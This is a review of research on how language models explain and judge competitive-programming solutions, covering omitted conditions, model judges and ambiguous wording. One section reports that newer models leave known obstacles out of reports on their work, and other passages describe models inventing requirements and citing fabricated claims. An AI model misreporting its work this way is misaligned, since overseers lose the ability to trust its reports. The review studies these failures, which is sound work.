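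Most human readers would assume the limit of 180 degrees without noticing that it was missing. But a Lean statement includes only the conditions written into it, so a faithful translation without the limit is false and cannot be proved. Whether an omission does harm therefore depends partly on who or what will use the text. A programmer who wants to reuse the reordering program on data that contains zeros needs to know that the values must be positive, even though a contestant can take this for granted.

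The defence of shorthand also depends on the writer having known the condition and chosen not to state it. The omission alone can't show this, but the surrounding sentences can provide evidence. The contestant's line contains nothing false, whereas GPT-4 wrote that the first number would equal zero, which is hard to reconcile with knowing that every number is at least 1. GPT-3.5's failure to mention the minus signs in Sign Swap is more open to interpretation, although its own failed program for the problem changed their number. Li and colleagues had also explicitly asked both models for a proof, so shorthand was less excusable than in a comment thread.

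If the text doesn't show why the writer omitted the condition that the numbers are positive, it can help to ask what the program would do if the list could contain a zero. A writer who left the condition out because it was obvious should be able to give an example such as 0, 5, 5 and point to the step that fails.

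## Missing and invented conditions in editorials by later models

In the 2023 study, the models only had to explain programs that the contest judge had already accepted. In most later studies, a model is given only the problem and has to find the solution as well as write the editorial. If it overlooks a condition, it may choose a method that fails, and the judge will reject the program. The newer studies therefore detect omissions that make the method fail but tend to miss those that only weaken the argument, so their error rates are not comparable with the 2023 ratings.

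### Programs written with and without editorials

Hadhoud and colleagues tested 19 models on their 83 problems, which come from three midterm contests at the National University of Singapore and four regional contests of the ICPC, the main international competition for university teams. They avoided contests hosted on large public sites such as Codeforces to lower the risk that the models had seen solutions in training. Each model wrote three C++ programs for every problem: one from the problem alone, one with an editorial it had written itself, and one with an expert's editorial. It had one attempt at each program, which had to pass all the official tests.

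| Problems solved | No editorial | Model's own editorial | Expert's editorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 models | 23.2% | 23.1% | 37.7% |
| Average, hardest third of problems | 8.0% | 6.5% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 68.7% | 83.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.0% | 31.3% | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.9% | 45.8% | 43.4% |

On average, a model's own editorial made no difference to the share of problems it solved, while an expert's raised it by 14.5 percentage points. GPT-5 solved 56 problems unaided, 57 with its own editorials and 69 with the experts'. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, solved eight fewer problems with its own editorials than unaided. DeepSeek-R1 solved 14 more, and did slightly better with its own editorials than with the experts'.

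Hadhoud and colleagues conclude that many models do not reliably write editorials that fully specify a correct algorithm, and that a flawed editorial can make the solver stick to a bad plan. Their prompt made the solver more likely to do so, because it said to follow the editorial exactly. But the pass rates don't show whether an editorial's reasons were sound, because the solver again had the problem statement and could work around a faulty explanation.

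*Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma et al., 2025) had already found a similar pattern in DeepSeek-V3 and three Qwen models on problems from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. The models' own editorials brought no significant gain, while the official ones helped much more. The paper reports using 200 problems, but the 200 contests it lists, at six problems each, would supply 1,200.

Zhang and colleagues also scored the editorials directly, by having OpenAI's o3-mini compare each one with the official editorial. Editorials scored up to 20 percentage points higher than programs, and the difference was largest on problems of medium difficulty. They think this shows that models often analyse a problem correctly but fail to implement that analysis. A lenient judge could produce the same difference, since a program has to pass every test, while o3-mini could accept a flawed editorial. They told the models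 to include "any necessary constraints from the problem statement", but gave each editorial a single correctness score, so the results don't show how often the editorials included those constraints.

### What an expert found in 22 editorials

Finding the missing conditions requires reading the editorials. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote editorials for all 11 problems of a 2025 midterm, and Hadhoud and colleagues gave the 22 editorials to a medallist of the International Olympiad in Informatics who had also competed in the ICPC World Finals. The expert, who did not know which model had written which, recorded whether each editorial misstated or omitted a crucial detail of the problem and whether its algorithm was correct.

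Only one of the 22 editorials had a wrong or missing crucial detail. The algorithm was correct in 15, and 12 of these led to accepted programs. Two of the other three programs ran out of time and one crashed. None of the seven editorials with an incorrect algorithm led to an accepted program. (The expert's "incorrect" includes methods that give the right answer too slowly.)

| Problem | Model | Fault in the algorithm |
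|---|---|---|
| Arts and Computing Students | DeepSeek-R1 | Lets students move freely |
| Arts and Computing Students | GPT-5 | Pairs students in a way that can waste seats |
| Chained Maimai Slides | DeepSeek-R1 | Relies on an invented constraint |
| Dependency Flood | GPT-5 | Tracks chains of courses in one direction only |
| Ficketts Conjecture for Polyominoes | DeepSeek-R1 | Scans whole shapes instead of their borders, so it is too slow |
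| Hungry Piplups | DeepSeek-R1 | Does not use a limit on the input, so it is too slow |
| Jaunt Through the Garden | DeepSeek-R1 | Switches midway from tracking two quantities to tracking one |

Chained Maimai Slides is the only case where the expert recorded a wrong or missing crucial detail, and it had both. In this problem, slides lead from one button to another. In a chain, each slide starts at the button where the previous one ended, and the last slide returns to the starting button. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the selected slides must form an Eulerian subgraph, meaning that every button has as many slides arriving as leaving. Hadhoud and colleagues say that the problem does not imply this constraint and that the constraint rules out valid answers made of several separate loops.

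Their explanation is doubtful, because the quoted constraint allows two separate loops, such as one from button 1 to 2 and back and another from 3 to 4 and back. Every button in these loops has one slide arriving and one leaving. The loops would be ruled out only if all the slides also had to form a single connected circuit. Many definitions of "Eulerian" include that requirement, but the quoted sentence does not. The expert described the algorithm as "Hallucinated", which may well be a fair judgment of the editorial. But the paper doesn't identify the missing detail, so the only crucial omission in the sample remains unexplained.

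The misreading of Arts and Computing Students is much clearer. Arts students (A) and computing students (C) sit in a row of seats divided into pairs, and every C must end up paired with an A. A student may move only into an empty seat next to their own, so students can't pass each other and their order never changes. The reader has to derive this condition from the rule for a single move, as with the number of minus signs in Sign Swap.

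DeepSeek-R1 treated this shift as free movement. According to the expert's summary, its method seats the mixed pairs first and the remaining arts students after them. In the problem's first example, the seats start as C-empty, A-A, A-C. The method would put an A at the end of the line, but the last student is a C and must stay last. A correct answer is C-A, A-empty, A-C.

The expert called this algorithm "completely wrong" and wrote that the editorial's interpretation of the problem "becomes wrong" where it assumes free movement. Yet the form records only a minor misleading detail, so the editorial counts among the 21 without a crucial error. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee call the equivalent fault in mathematics "silent problem reformulation", in which a model solves an easier problem and presents the result as a solution to the original. In one of their examples, the model answered a research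 question with a construction that the question had explicitly excluded.

GPT-5 kept the students in order but got this problem wrong. It paired neighbours of different types from left to right, without showing that this uses the fewest pairs of seats. The expert gave a counterexample with five pairs of seats and the students A, A, C, A, A, C, C, A, A. Pairing the first C with the A before it leaves three arts students who each need a pair of seats to themselves, so six pairs are needed. Pairing that C with the A after it lets the first two arts students sit together, and five pairs are enough. The official editorial notes that many teams in the contest also tried a wrong method of the same general type.

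In Dependency Flood, some university courses must come before others, and a student has a fixed number of semesters to finish them all. The program must accept or reject each proposed dependency. Putting course u before course v joins the longest chain of courses ending at u to the longest chain starting at v, so the program must track both. GPT-5's editorial tracked only the chains ending at each course.

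The first example in the problem statement shows why checking only backwards is not enough. There are two semesters, course 3 already comes before course 4, and the proposal puts course 1 before course 3. Nothing comes before course 1, so a backwards check finds a chain of two courses and accepts the proposal. But course 4 must follow course 3, which makes a chain of three, so the correct answer is to reject it. The expert thought minor edits would repair GPT-5's editorial, which interpreted the problem correctly but left out half of the method.

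In the problem Hungry Piplups, DeepSeek-R1 ignored a condition, which made its method too slow rather than incorrect. Penguins head for numbered icebergs, and each moves on to the next free one if its target is taken. The input can contain a million recorded trips and 5,000 operations, most of which may be queries about a range of trips, but every target is at most 500. DeepSeek-R1 simulated the trips without using that limit, which can take billions of steps. GPT-5 listed the limit under "Constraints to exploit", built its method on it and warned at the end that the method relies on it. It also explained what to change if a target could be 0, which is useful because the problem statement gives two conflicting ranges for the targets.

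According to the expert's notes, four of the seven incorrect algorithms involve a condition that the editorial invented, altered or failed to use. The fourth, for Ficketts Conjecture, misses that a convex shape has few border cells for its size. DeepSeek-R1 wrote all four. The count of one in 22 therefore understates how often mishandled conditions make a solution incorrect. GPT-5 had no such case in 11 editorials, but with so few, its true rate could be as high as about one in four. The 11 problems also came from one contest, and the expert rated all of them easy or moderate to understand.

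### Omissions in editorials marked correct

In Easygoing Workplace, every worker except the one at the top has a superior. The input section guarantees that B_i < i, which means that a superior always has a smaller number than the people below. Both models left this condition out of their editorials. The expert noted the omission in both but did not count it as crucial, and marked both algorithms correct.

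That decision was reasonable. The expert also noted that the solution doesn't rely on the numbering. Both editorials use the hierarchy itself, whereas the official solution uses a simple pattern in the numbers. Grading with a checklist taken from the official editorial would therefore have penalized both models for omitting something they didn't use.

DeepSeek-R1's editorial for Dependency Flood describes a correct algorithm, but its explanation has a more serious gap, which the expert did not record. The editorial argues that the courses in a chain must fall in different semesters, so a set of dependencies is acceptable "only if" its longest chain has no more courses than there are semesters. This justifies every rejection, but the editorial doesn't show that there are enough semesters whenever no chain is too long, which is needed to justify an acceptance.

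The converse is true, because the student can take each course in the semester whose number equals the length of the longest chain ending at that course. This schedule may put many courses into one semester. The problem allows a student to take any number of courses at once, but the editorial omits this condition.

The argument fails without that condition. Suppose there are four courses and two semesters, with at most two courses in each. Course 1 must come before courses 2 and 3, which is possible if the student takes 1 and 4 first. If course 1 must also come before course 4, the longest chain still contains two courses, so the method accepts the new requirement. But courses 2, 3 and 4 would then all have to fit into the second semester, which has room for only two.

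The prompt told DeepSeek-R1 to finish by explaining why its solution is correct, but its final "Explanation" section mostly repeats the steps. The official editorial explains correctness no better. It asserts that the two conditions are equivalent without proving it, and gives only the word "Exercise" as the proof of its main lemma. Many readers could fill in both gaps, but comparing a model's editorial with the official one would not reveal that anything was missing.

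The expert's form also has no field for whether the argument is complete, so a correct algorithm with an incomplete or circular justification would get full marks, as DeepSeek-R1's did here.

### A model as the judge

Because expert readers are scarce, Hadhoud and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro label the editorials of all 19 models, using the official editorial as a reference. Its labels for whether the algorithm was correct matched the expert's on 18 of the 22 editorials the expert had read. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.611. Gemini's verdicts also predicted, for every model, which programs would pass. Its ratings of error severity were less reliable, with a kappa of 0.152.

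For missing crucial details, the judge and the expert agreed on 21 of the 22 editorials, but kappa was 0. The expert flagged one editorial, so the judge must have flagged none. A judge that always answered "nothing missing" would have done equally well. For wrong crucial details, the figures imply that the judge missed the expert's case and flagged a different editorial.

Hadhoud and colleagues keep these labels out of their main analysis but use them in an appendix to conclude that most editorials by all 19 models contain no crucial misunderstanding of the problem. The labels add little support to this conclusion, which may still be right, because the judge that produced them missed the one known case.

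Omissions may be especially hard for models to notice. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted errors in answer keys and asked models to review the keys. The models detected wrongly added answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. After a correction for false alarms, their detection of missing answers was barely distinguishable from chance. A reviewer can check an added answer directly, but has to work out what belongs in the key to notice a missing one. This evidence is only suggestive for a judge like Gemini 3 Pro, because answer keys are much simpler than correctness arguments, and most of the tested models were fairly small and answered without extended reasoning.

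The same study found that test suites written by models accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs, although the same models were fairly good at judging whether a program was correct. Chen and colleagues say that the suites imposed requirements that are not in the specification. Many of these requirements were probably miscalculations, since the models had chosen good inputs but had often worked out the wrong outputs for them. When the researchers replaced the wrong outputs with those of a correct program, the number of usable suites rose by a factor of 3.3 to 10.6.

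### Evidence on newer models

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 both date from 2025, and the best systems now solve much harder problems. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that an OpenAI system solved all five algorithm problems at the 2026 AtCoder World Tour Finals, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. Such a system presumably makes few of the mistakes in the table of incorrect algorithms, since each of those led to a rejected program. The result doesn't show whether its explanations would include every necessary condition.

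No study published by early December 2026 appears to measure how often current frontier models omit a necessary condition when they explain a correct program, though several come close. In one of these, *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*, Jha and Jha (2026) asked models to write a plan and a mathematical proof before the code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 200 of 315 older Codeforces problems this way, compared with 196 when it wrote only code. GPT-4o solved 116 this way, down from 145 with only code. Jha and Jha did not grade the proofs, and they ran each program on at most three public tests. They also limited each response to 2,048 tokens, a few pages of text, so a long proof could leave too little room for the program.

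The system in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* must give an explanation and a confidence score with every program. This produces many explanations from a very strong solver, but the competition scores only the code.

*Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (November 2026) tests reasoning directly by having five models try to prove that pairs of programs are equivalent, first without help and then with feedback from a verifier. This is a stricter test than comparison with an official editorial. But every pair in the benchmark is equivalent, so the results cannot show whether a model would notice that removing a condition had made the claim false.

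## Why a model's reasons can fail to support its verdict

An incomplete explanation of an accepted program may sound complete because the model already has the right conclusion, so any fluent argument will seem to reach it. There are at least three other possible causes. The model may be more likely to judge code correct when it resembles the problem statement. The conditions may be scattered across the statement, so that the model never combines them. Human readers and grading models may also reward fluent text, so that models learn to write it.

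These causes would need different remedies. The most useful evidence comes from studies that separate a model's yes-or-no verdict on a program from the reasons it gives.

### Judging programs without being told they are correct

In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) gave three models a requirement in plain English and a correct program, and asked whether the program met the requirement. The roughly 700 short Python tasks came from the public benchmarks HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. One prompt asked only for a verdict, a second also asked for a reason, and a third asked for a reason and a corrected program.

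On HumanEval, GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the correct programs when it gave only a verdict, 22.0% when it also had to give a reason, and 11.0% when it also had to offer a fix. Acceptance fell less for the other two models, from 78.0% to 67.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 59.1% to 53.0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. There were exceptions to this decline on the other benchmarks, such as Claude accepting more of the MBPP programs when it had to give a reason.

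Every program in that study was correct, so a model that always answered yes would have scored perfectly. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) removed this weakness by pairing each correct program with a buggy one. The table gives the share of correct programs that each of five models rejected.

| Model | HumanEval: verdict only | With reason | With reason and fix | MBPP: verdict only | With reason | With reason and fix |
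|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |

Every model rejected more correct programs on every benchmark when asked for a reason and a fix than when asked only for a verdict. Asking for a reason alone had mixed effects, and Mistral Small rejected fewer correct programs with that prompt.

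GPT-4o rarely accepted buggy programs, and the longer prompts made it do so even less often. On HumanEval's 164 tasks, the number of buggy programs it accepted fell from 4 to 0, but the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 43 to 120. As a result, it gave 208 right verdicts out of 328, down from 281. Mistral Small, by contrast, accepted 40% of the buggy QuixBugs programs when it gave only a verdict.

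The exact rates are not very reliable. With the verdict-only prompt, GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of the correct HumanEval programs in the first study and 26.2% in the second. Jin and Chen also acknowledge that some requirements can be read in more than one way, so a rejection may be reasonable. But neither the difference between studies nor the ambiguous requirements explain why the same model rejected more of the same programs when the prompt changed. All five models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

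### Reasons that come after the verdict

The longest prompt first asks for a yes or no on whether the program is correct, then for an explanation and a fix only if the answer is no. A language model writes its answer in order, so an explanation that comes after the verdict can't have caused the model to reject the program. The prompt's wording is a more likely cause, because instructions about what to do with a faulty program suggest that there is a fault to find.

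Jin and Chen sorted the reasons for 4,190 false rejections. In nearly half (48.2%), the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without naming an input on which it would fail. In another 14.1%, the model relied on a requirement it had added, in 13.2% it cited a supposed boundary error, such as < in place of ≤, and in 11.7% it misread the requirement. It rarely complained about speed or style.

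A model that rejects a correct program and one that approves it uncritically both fail to explain how the verdict follows from the specification. "The logic is wrong", with no failing input, supports a verdict no better than GPT-3.5's assertion that the moves in Sign Swap can sort the list. A model that invents a requirement when rejecting a program, or omits a condition when proving one correct, is reasoning about a different problem from the one it was given.

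The effect of the prompt also makes it more plausible that models write weaker arguments when told that a program is correct. If asking for a fix pushes a model towards finding faults, asking for a proof of correctness may push it towards overlooking them. This remains a conjecture, because neither of Jin and Chen's studies told the models that a program was correct. A direct test would present the same subtly wrong program with and without the claim that a judge had accepted it, and compare the arguments. The reordering program would suit this test well if the problem were changed to allow zeros.

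Models also gave wrong reasons for some correct verdicts. When a model correctly rejected a buggy program, Jin and Chen had GPT-4o compare the model's reason with the known bug. Depending on the model and benchmark, the reasons matched the bug's symptom, such as a wrong output, in 91% to 100% of cases, but matched the type of bug in only 38% to 75%.

The paper's example shows how rough these labels are. A function should count the digits of a number by removing them one at a time until the number reaches 0, but the buggy version stops at 12. The model correctly wrote that the loop stops at 12 and should continue to 0. Its explanation still counted as a mismatch because the model labeled the fault as missing logic instead of a wrong value.

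The grading also missed a real error in that explanation. The model correctly wrote that the loop stops too early on 12345, which shrinks to 1234, 123 and then 12. It also wrote that the same thing happens on 11223305, but repeatedly removing the last digit of that number never produces 12, so the loop reaches 0 and runs forever. The model gave the right verdict and identified the right line of code, but it was wrong about what the program does with the second number.

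Running a model's proposed fix is a better way to check its rejection of a program than reading its reason. Jin and Chen ran the original program and the model's fix on the same tests, and overturned the rejection if the two behaved alike or only the original passed. The average false rejection rate for the five models on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%. However, this method uses the benchmark's own tests, and anyone who has those could run the original program on them without asking a model.

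### Correct verdicts and resemblance to familiar code

Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, audited explanations of security flaws in C and C++ code. Many of these flaws are "use-after-free" errors, in which a program releases a piece of memory and then reads it. In the paper's opening example, a function removes an entry from a cache's index, releases the entry's memory if nothing else is using it, and then writes the entry's name to a log. The last step is the flaw because it may read memory that has already been released. The model correctly judged the function vulnerable but identified an earlier line as the flaw, because a misleading comment there suggested that removing the entry from the index also released its memory. An engineer who fixed only that line would leave the actual flaw in place.

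To find such errors automatically, Hu and colleagues had six models fill in a structured record of the variables, each step that changes the memory state, the paths through the code, and the verdict. They checked the records for eight kinds of error, using 851 vulnerable functions, each paired with its repaired version.

| Error in the record | Correct verdicts | Incorrect verdicts |
|---|---|---|
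| Missing or invented variables, operations or starting states | 51% | 48% |
| Unsupported assumptions about code or conventions | no rate given | no rate given |
| A wrong change of state, such as treating memory as released when it is not | 39% | 39% |
| Losing track of two names for the same memory | no rate given | no rate given |
| Skipped steps | 31% | 31% |
| Paths that do not exist | 23% | 22% |
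| Reliance on code that can never run | 0% | 0% |
| A verdict that contradicts the rest of the record | 64% | 59% |

The two rows without rates depend on another model's judgement, which proved unreliable. In every other row, the records for correct verdicts contain about as many errors as those for incorrect ones.

Some of these errors may be clerical. For example, the check for non-existent paths only flags steps that refer to a path the model had not declared. Hu and colleagues tested their checker by planting errors in records, and did not have experts review what it flagged in the real ones. The difficulty of the task also matters. In a smaller audit of 64 pairs, four models judged only 46% to 60% of functions correctly, where guessing would give about 50%. If many correct verdicts are lucky guesses, the reasons behind them would probably be no better than the reasons behind wrong verdicts.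 The near-equal rates are therefore weak evidence about contest programs that a model understands well.

That smaller audit is still strong evidence that a correct verdict can rest on a wrong reason, because two security experts read every answer. GPT-5.6 Sol judged 59% of the functions correctly but identified the right kind of flaw in only 13% of the vulnerable ones. Hu and colleagues state in their abstract that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but their results don't show this. The closest result is that 61% of the outside facts Claude Sonnet 5 cited were wrong.

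The paired functions also help test whether models rely on resemblance. In 32.3% of the 777 pairs compared, the record for the repaired function contained exactly the same kinds of error as the one for the vulnerable function. All six models wrongly flagged the same 103 safe functions, whereas only 37 vulnerable functions were missed by all six. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models react to code that looks dangerous and then invent a path to justify the verdict.

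This is reasonable evidence that the models often failed to notice the change that mattered. It is weaker evidence that resemblance was the cause, because a repair usually alters only a few lines, and a model that misreads the unchanged part would make the same mistakes on both versions. Also, the code here resembled known flaws, and the models rejected it. Whether models approve code because it resembles its problem statement is a separate question, which one could test by hiding the statement while the model describes the code.

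### Scattered and missing conditions

If models omit conditions because they are scattered through the problem statement, collecting the conditions first should help. In one of the prompts in their 2025 study, Jin and Chen asked the model to list everything the requirement demanded and then check the program against each item. Compared with asking only for a verdict, this raised the share of correct programs accepted in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. GPT-4o's share rose from 52.4% to 72.0% on HumanEval but fell from 63.7% to 48.3% on MBPP.

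These results barely test the idea. All the programs were correct, so a prompt that made the models more lenient would have had the same effect. The requirements were also short, which left little room to scatter conditions. A better experiment would take long contest problem statements and move a necessary condition closer to or further from the sentence where it matters, without rewording it.

The evidence is clearer for conditions that are missing from the prompt altogether. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?*, examine an AI-generated bug report sent to the developers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data. The report warned that the program might copy text into a space too small for it. The code checks the length just before copying, so this can happen only if another function, which the report did not show, returns text with a length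 value that is too small. The report omitted this precondition. Its warning would be right about a program in which that function could return such a value, but it was wrong about cURL.

Liu and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 fifteen false claims that a solution to a contest problem could violate its postcondition. For each claim, the model had to build a complete, runnable example of the failure. It succeeded for seven, but only with inputs that the original tests ruled out, such as years outside the permitted range or text in an unexpected encoding. When the researchers added the missing conditions to the prompt, the model found no example for any of the fifteen.

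GPT-5.4 followed these conditions once the prompt stated them. But Liu and colleagues had chosen them by hand to rule out those particular failures, and using conditions that have already been picked out is much easier for the model than finding the relevant one in a page of text. The experiment shows that a missing condition can lead a model to a wrong conclusion, but not that scattering the conditions has the same effect. It also can't explain why GPT-4 overlooked a condition that was in its prompt.

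### Whether graders reward fluency

The claim that graders reward fluency means both that graders overlook gaps in well-written explanations and that models write such explanations as a result.

Hu and colleagues provide some evidence for the first part. They also had models explain their verdicts in ordinary prose and asked other models to judge the explanations. The judges found no error in 86.8% of the cases where the automatic checker had found one in the structured record. In one record, a variable is set to point to nothing and then used in the next step. This is a standard error, but the same record reports that no such error occurs. A judge wrote that the analysis "correctly describes the bug, tracing all relevant pointer/state paths".

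The 86.8% is probably an overestimate of how much the judges missed. The judges read the prose, but the checker read records the models wrote in response to a different prompt, so some of the errors may not have been in the prose.

In a fairer comparison, the checker and the model judges examined the same structured records, which contained planted errors. For errors in the sequence of steps, including deleted steps, GPT-4.1 caught 10% to 44%, depending on the type of error, while the checker caught 59% to 71%. Hu and colleagues suggest that model judges miss such gaps because the text is fluent. But Mistral Large caught 94% to 100% of the same errors, with almost no false alarms of that kind. The researchers also did not vary the fluency of the text, so its effect is unproven.

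People can be lenient too. In the 2023 study, a programmer gave a positive score to GPT-4's proof for the Doremy problem, although it assumed what it needed to prove. Training a model on such scores would do little to teach it to fill such gaps. This could plausibly explain why models write incomplete proofs, but these studies did not test the idea, since none of them followed a model through training.

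### Omitted conditions and unreported obstacles

In November 2026, OpenAI described a different kind of omission. Its new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, as relayed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour in a section titled "Blocker Deception".

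When GPT-4 failed to use the condition that all the numbers were positive, a reader could find the missing condition in the problem statement and repair the proof. But the problem statement won't show what obstacles a model met while working. If a coding agent can't open a test file and reports only that the program is finished, the reader needs a log of what the agent did to find out that the tests never ran.

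The two omissions also suggest different faults in the model. A model that leaves out a condition may have failed to infer that the argument needs it, which is a failure of reasoning. OpenAI describes a model leaving out obstacles it had already met, which is a failure of honest reporting. A rise in unreported obstacles is therefore not evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra omits more conditions when it explains a program.

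An explanation can have a gap and also hide that the model knew about it. Suppose a model tries to prove that the reordered list is beautiful, gets stuck because it has not used the fact that the numbers are positive, and writes "clearly" in place of the missing step. A reader could repair the proof from the problem statement, but would need a record of the failed attempt to learn that the model had known about the gap.

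## How ambiguous wording misleads a solver

An explanation can include every necessary condition and still lead a programmer who follows its wording to write the wrong program. Li and colleagues warned that the term "original array" in GPT-3.5's one-sentence summary of Sign Swap could mislead, and it is easy to write wrong programs that follow the summary.

### Three programs from one sentence

According to that summary, the program counts the negative numbers and builds a new array with "all negative elements on the left" and the positive ones after them. It then sorts this array and checks whether the result matches "the original array".

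Two parts of this wording are unclear. A programmer could put the negative elements on the left by moving only the minus signs, as the accepted program does, or by moving whole numbers. "Original array" could mean the new list before sorting, as in the accepted program, or the input list.

| Misreading | Input | New list | Program's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move whole numbers | 1, 3, −2 | −2, 1, 3 | yes | no |
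| Move whole numbers | 3, 1, −2 | −2, 3, 1 | no | yes |
| Compare with the input | 1, −2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | no | yes |

For 1, 3, −2, the only minus sign has to go first, which gives −1, 3, 2, and this is out of order. For 3, 1, −2, swapping the signs of the 3 and the −2 gives −3, 1, 2, which is in order. A solver that moves whole numbers instead of signs therefore wrongly accepts some lists and wrongly rejects others.

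A program that compares the sorted list with the input only checks whether the input was already in order. It never wrongly answers "yes", but it answers "no" for every list that needs at least one swap. A programmer who also moved whole numbers would get the same behaviour. The sentence therefore allows three different behaviours, only one of which is correct.

In its longer explanation, GPT-3.5 used the term in both senses. "The original array b" means the new list, but "the original array" in the next sentence means the input. Where the letter b appears, it is enough to prevent the misreading. The human-written description in the paper prevents the other misreading by referring to negative "signs" instead of negative elements.

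A real solver might avoid both mistakes. The problem statement makes clear that a move swaps signs, and a careful reader might notice that the program would have no reason to count the negative numbers if it only checked whether the input is in order. But the sentence doesn't follow the prompt's instruction to make each part of the explanation clear on its own.

### A quantity that runs backwards

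GPT-4's explanation of the Doremy problem is unclear about direction. GPT-4 wrote that if a contest's difficulty exceeds Doremy's "current IQ" and her current IQ is below her initial IQ, she should test the contest and her IQ will increase. It also wrote that if her current IQ is at least her initial IQ, she should skip the contest.

The accepted program starts a counter at zero and works from the last day to the first. The counter is the IQ that Doremy needs at the start of a day for the tests chosen from that day on. Testing a difficult contest lowers her IQ by one, so she needs one more point before the test than after it, and the counter rises as the program moves back through the days.

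GPT-4 mentioned the reversal but did not make clear that "current IQ" and "increase" follow the order of the program instead of the order of the days. Suppose Doremy has an IQ of 1 and there are two contests of difficulty 1 and 2, in that order. She can test both, because she loses her last point only after testing the second. A programmer who takes "current IQ" literally would start it at 1. Working backwards, the program would reach the contest of difficulty 2 first and skip it, because her current IQ would already equal her initial IQ. She would test one contest instead of two.

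GPT-4 gave the correct starting value, zero, in its step-by-step description but not in the explanation or the proof. It wrote in the explanation that the tester should skip a contest because her IQ "will not decrease", but in the proof it wrote that she should skip it because her IQ "will decrease". These reasons agree only if the first refers to skipping the contest and the second to testing it, and the reader has to guess that.

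### Kinds of unclear wording

The table adds two more kinds of fault to those in the Sign Swap and Doremy explanations.

| Fault | Wording | Possible readings | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear referent | "the original array" | The input, or the new list before sorting | 1, −2, 3 gives "no" or "yes" |
| Unclear operation | Put negative elements on the left | Move whole numbers, or only their signs | 1, 3, −2 gives "yes" or "no" |
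| Unclear direction | Her IQ "will increase" | As the days pass, or as the program moves back | Doremy tests one contest or two |
| Unclear boundary | Add the whole numbers from 1 up to 3 | Include 3, or stop before it | 6 or 3 |
| Lost "otherwise" | If the number is divisible by 3, print "Fizz" | Always, or only if no earlier check succeeded | 15 prints several words or one |

The last row comes from FizzBuzz, a common exercise for beginners. The program prints "FizzBuzz" for numbers divisible by both 3 and 5, otherwise "Fizz" for those divisible by 3, and otherwise "Buzz" for those divisible by 5. If an explanation lists the same three checks without "otherwise", a reader could write a program that prints all three words for 15.

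In *Automatic Generation of Programming Exercises and Code Explanations with Large Language Models*, Sarsa, Denny and colleagues (2022) examined 20 line-by-line explanations of four introductory programs, written by Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. Some lines had "less than or equal to" where the code had "less than", and some left unclear that a check applied only when earlier ones had failed. The researchers marked strictly and counted both as errors. By this standard, 117 of the 174 lines (67%) were correct.

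Some of the other 33% were clear but false. For example, Codex often explained `speed > 100` as "if speed is less than 100". Writing "less than or equal to" for "less than" is also false. A boundary is ambiguous only if the wording doesn't say whether the boundary value is included, as with "up to".

*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) classifies ambiguity by its source in the sentence. In lexical ambiguity, one word has several meanings. In a request for strings that contain a given "pattern", the pattern could be exact text or a search expression in which some characters have special meanings. In syntactic ambiguity, the grammar allows several readings, as when it is unclear what "it" refers to. In semantic ambiguity, a whole phrase has several meanings. Removing "duplicate occurrences" from 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 could leave 1, 3, 5 or 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.

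Their examples of the fourth kind, which they call vagueness, are closer to omitted conditions. In one, the original task is to find the product of a number's odd digits, and the rewritten task is to find "the product of the digits". For 3526, the original answer is 15, but anyone who read only the rewritten task would reasonably answer 180.

### What unclear problem statements cost

Several studies have measured how many more wrong programs models write when the problem statement is made unclear. None of them altered an explanation of a solution, so their results do not directly show how many more errors an ambiguous explanation causes.

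In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 rewrite the short Python tasks in HumanEval and MBPP to make them incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory. Five reviewers found that 85% of the rewrites sounded natural and 93% had the intended fault, and the researchers corrected the others by hand. They then tested seven models, and the table shows the share of tasks that two of them solved in one attempt.

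| Model and benchmark | Original | Incomplete | Ambiguous | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, HumanEval | 73.8% | 45.1% | 34.8% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, HumanEval | 86.0% | 61.1% | 56.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4, MBPP | 38.6% | 10.4% | 15.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MBPP | 50.3% | 31.2% | 32.8% | 14.7% |

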